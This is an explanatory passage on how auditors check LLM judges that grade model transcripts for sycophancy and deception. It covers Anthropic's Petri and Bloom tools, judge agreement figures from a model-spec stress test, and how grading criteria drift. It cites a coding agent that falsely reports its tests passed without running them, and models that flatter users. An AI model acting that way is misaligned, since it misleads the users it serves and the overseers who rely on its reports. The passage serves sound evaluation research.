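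To find out why graders disagree, the developer can take 20 disagreements and have each grader explain their verdict before seeing the others' reasons. She then corrects mistakes, supplies any missing documents, writes down how to interpret any unclear wording, and asks for new grades. Any remaining disagreement is probably about values. This also works with an LLM judge.

### Grading flattery and honesty

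All four causes are harder to deal with in tests of a model's general behaviour than in call summaries. Companies that develop models test for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and for deception, usually by having an LLM judge read conversation transcripts.

A user pastes in a business plan and asks for an opinion. The model praises the idea for two sentences and then says the margins look thin. One grader may call this flattery because the model praised revenue figures that were added up wrongly, an error the other grader missed. They may also disagree about whether praise counts as flattery when criticism follows. Even with a rule on that, they need to know how good the plan is, which may take an investor to judge, and whether the company that deployed the model had told it to encourage beginners. Two graders who know all this may still disagree about how gently to treat a nervous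 first-time founder.

Missing context is a particular problem when judging honesty. In one of its audits, Anthropic describes deception as giving false information to achieve an objective or avoid detection. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed but never ran them, a judge that sees only the conversation can't tell that the report is false. It needs the log of the agent's actions. Even the log doesn't show why the agent made the false report. The agent may have been hiding a failure, or it may have produced the sentence that usually ends such a task. Adding graders and clarifying the definition won't reveal the reason. Giving graders the option "false, purpose unclear" would at least separate these cases from clear deception and honest mistakes.

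When raters disagree about values, an audit can report how many called a reply flattering instead of giving one verdict. A company that wants to act on the result still needs a threshold. Civil Comments, a collection of online comments graded for toxicity, uses a threshold of half the raters. A company that worries more about flattery than about bluntness could reasonably act when only a quarter of raters call a reply flattering.

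### How recent audits checked their judges

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, runs such tests automatically. One model plays the user and sets up situations, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its tests of Sonnet 4.5. The first published trial tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions on subjects including deception, sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions.

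In Petri, the judge scores each conversation on several qualities, and people review the most worrying ones. Their review is a good check for false alarms, but as with the insurance agent's answers, only a random sample of the remaining transcripts shows what the judge missed. The sample also has to be large, because if the judge missed 20 cases of serious flattery among 960 transcripts, a random 100 would contain only about two.

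Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, turns a description of a behaviour into a test. One of its published tests is for "delusional sycophancy". Claude Opus 4.1 scores each conversation for the behaviour, and the main result is the share that score at least 7 out of 10. Each test has 100 conversations, and the error bars show how much the result varied over three repetitions. The error bars don't include errors the judge makes every time, because the same judge scored all three repetitions. A fixed cut-off magnifies such errors. If ten conversations deserve a 7 or higher and another 15 deserve a 6, a judge that scores one point too high will produce a result of 25 per cent instead of 10.

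*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed agreement figures, which come from comparing judges with each other. The study examined model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and collected replies from 12 models. Three LLM judges then read OpenAI's specification and decided whether each of 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models complied with it.

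| Pair of judges | Share of replies flagged by each | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 48.1% and 35.5% | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1% and 36.5% | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% and 36.5% | 76.8% | 0.50 |

The kappa for each pair of judges can be calculated from the published percentages. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for all three judges together. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two judges and uses their average flagging rate to calculate chance agreement. The judges flagged 40 per cent of replies on average, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The pairs agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

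Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged and o3 passed about 23 per cent of all the replies, but o3 flagged and Claude passed another 10 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than oversights. In one of their examples, a parent asks for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model provides one. o3 passed the reply because everything in it was correct. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established science conflicted with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. The criterion is ambiguous, since the specification's writers could settle whether an omission can be dishonest. In another example, a model refuses to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal,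 and Claude objected that the user was entitled to have her own family's text rewritten. A clearer rule would make the judges agree here too, but people would still disagree about whether it was the right rule.

These examples support the researchers' explanation but don't show how often careless errors caused the disagreements. Measuring that would require people to grade a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which judge gave which grade. The figure of 0.42 was also calculated without human grades. Judges could agree perfectly and still share a mistake, such as treating every disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

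Disagreement among the judges also had a large effect on the study's results. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests where all five OpenAI models broke the specification. Among the requests on which the models' replies differed most, this happened in 9.7 per cent of cases if at least two of the three judges had to flag each reply, and in 49.4 per cent if one judge was enough. Either figure should be quoted with the number of judges required.

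Some auditors have no human grades to compare a judge's scores with, for example when they work in a language with few annotators. SimpleAudit's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* uses substitutes, such as checking that the judge's scores separate known safe models from known unsafe ones. Failing this check rules a judge out, but a judge that passes may be responding to another difference between the models, such as how often they refuse.

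### When the criteria came from the transcripts

Even a good comparison between a judge and human raters depends on where the raters' standard came from. Anthropic writes that Bloom's users typically "iterate locally on sample evaluations until they capture what they intend" before running a large test. This is sensible, since few people can define delusional sycophancy properly before seeing examples. But their standard can change as they read, as it did for EvalGen's users.

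Suppose a researcher reads 30 transcripts from a model that opens nearly every reply with praise. She adds "opens with unearned praise" to her definition of flattery and adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with her. Because she fitted both the definition and the judge to those 30 transcripts, she grades 200 new ones from the same model without seeing the judge's scores. The kappa between her grades and the judge's is 0.8, which is good evidence that the judge applies her present standard to this model's replies about as she would.

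Next she tests a second model, which never praises anyone but leaves out every serious criticism. She and the judge might both fail to count this as flattery, because the transcripts that shaped her definition contained no examples of it. Kappa could stay at 0.8 while both miss the second model's main fault. The check can't detect this because it compares the judge's labels with hers, not with the labels she would have given if she had read the second model's transcripts first.

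A team can reduce the risk by drafting the criteria from transcripts of several models, then finalizing and dating them before anyone grades the test sample. Someone who did not help write the criteria should grade part of that sample twice, first using only a plain description such as "tells the user what they want to hear", and later using the full criteria. If the two sets of grades differ a lot, the criteria no longer match the plain description. That may be an improvement, because the plain description is vague, but the team would have to justify the change, and a high kappa between the judge and the person who wrote the criteria would not help them do so.
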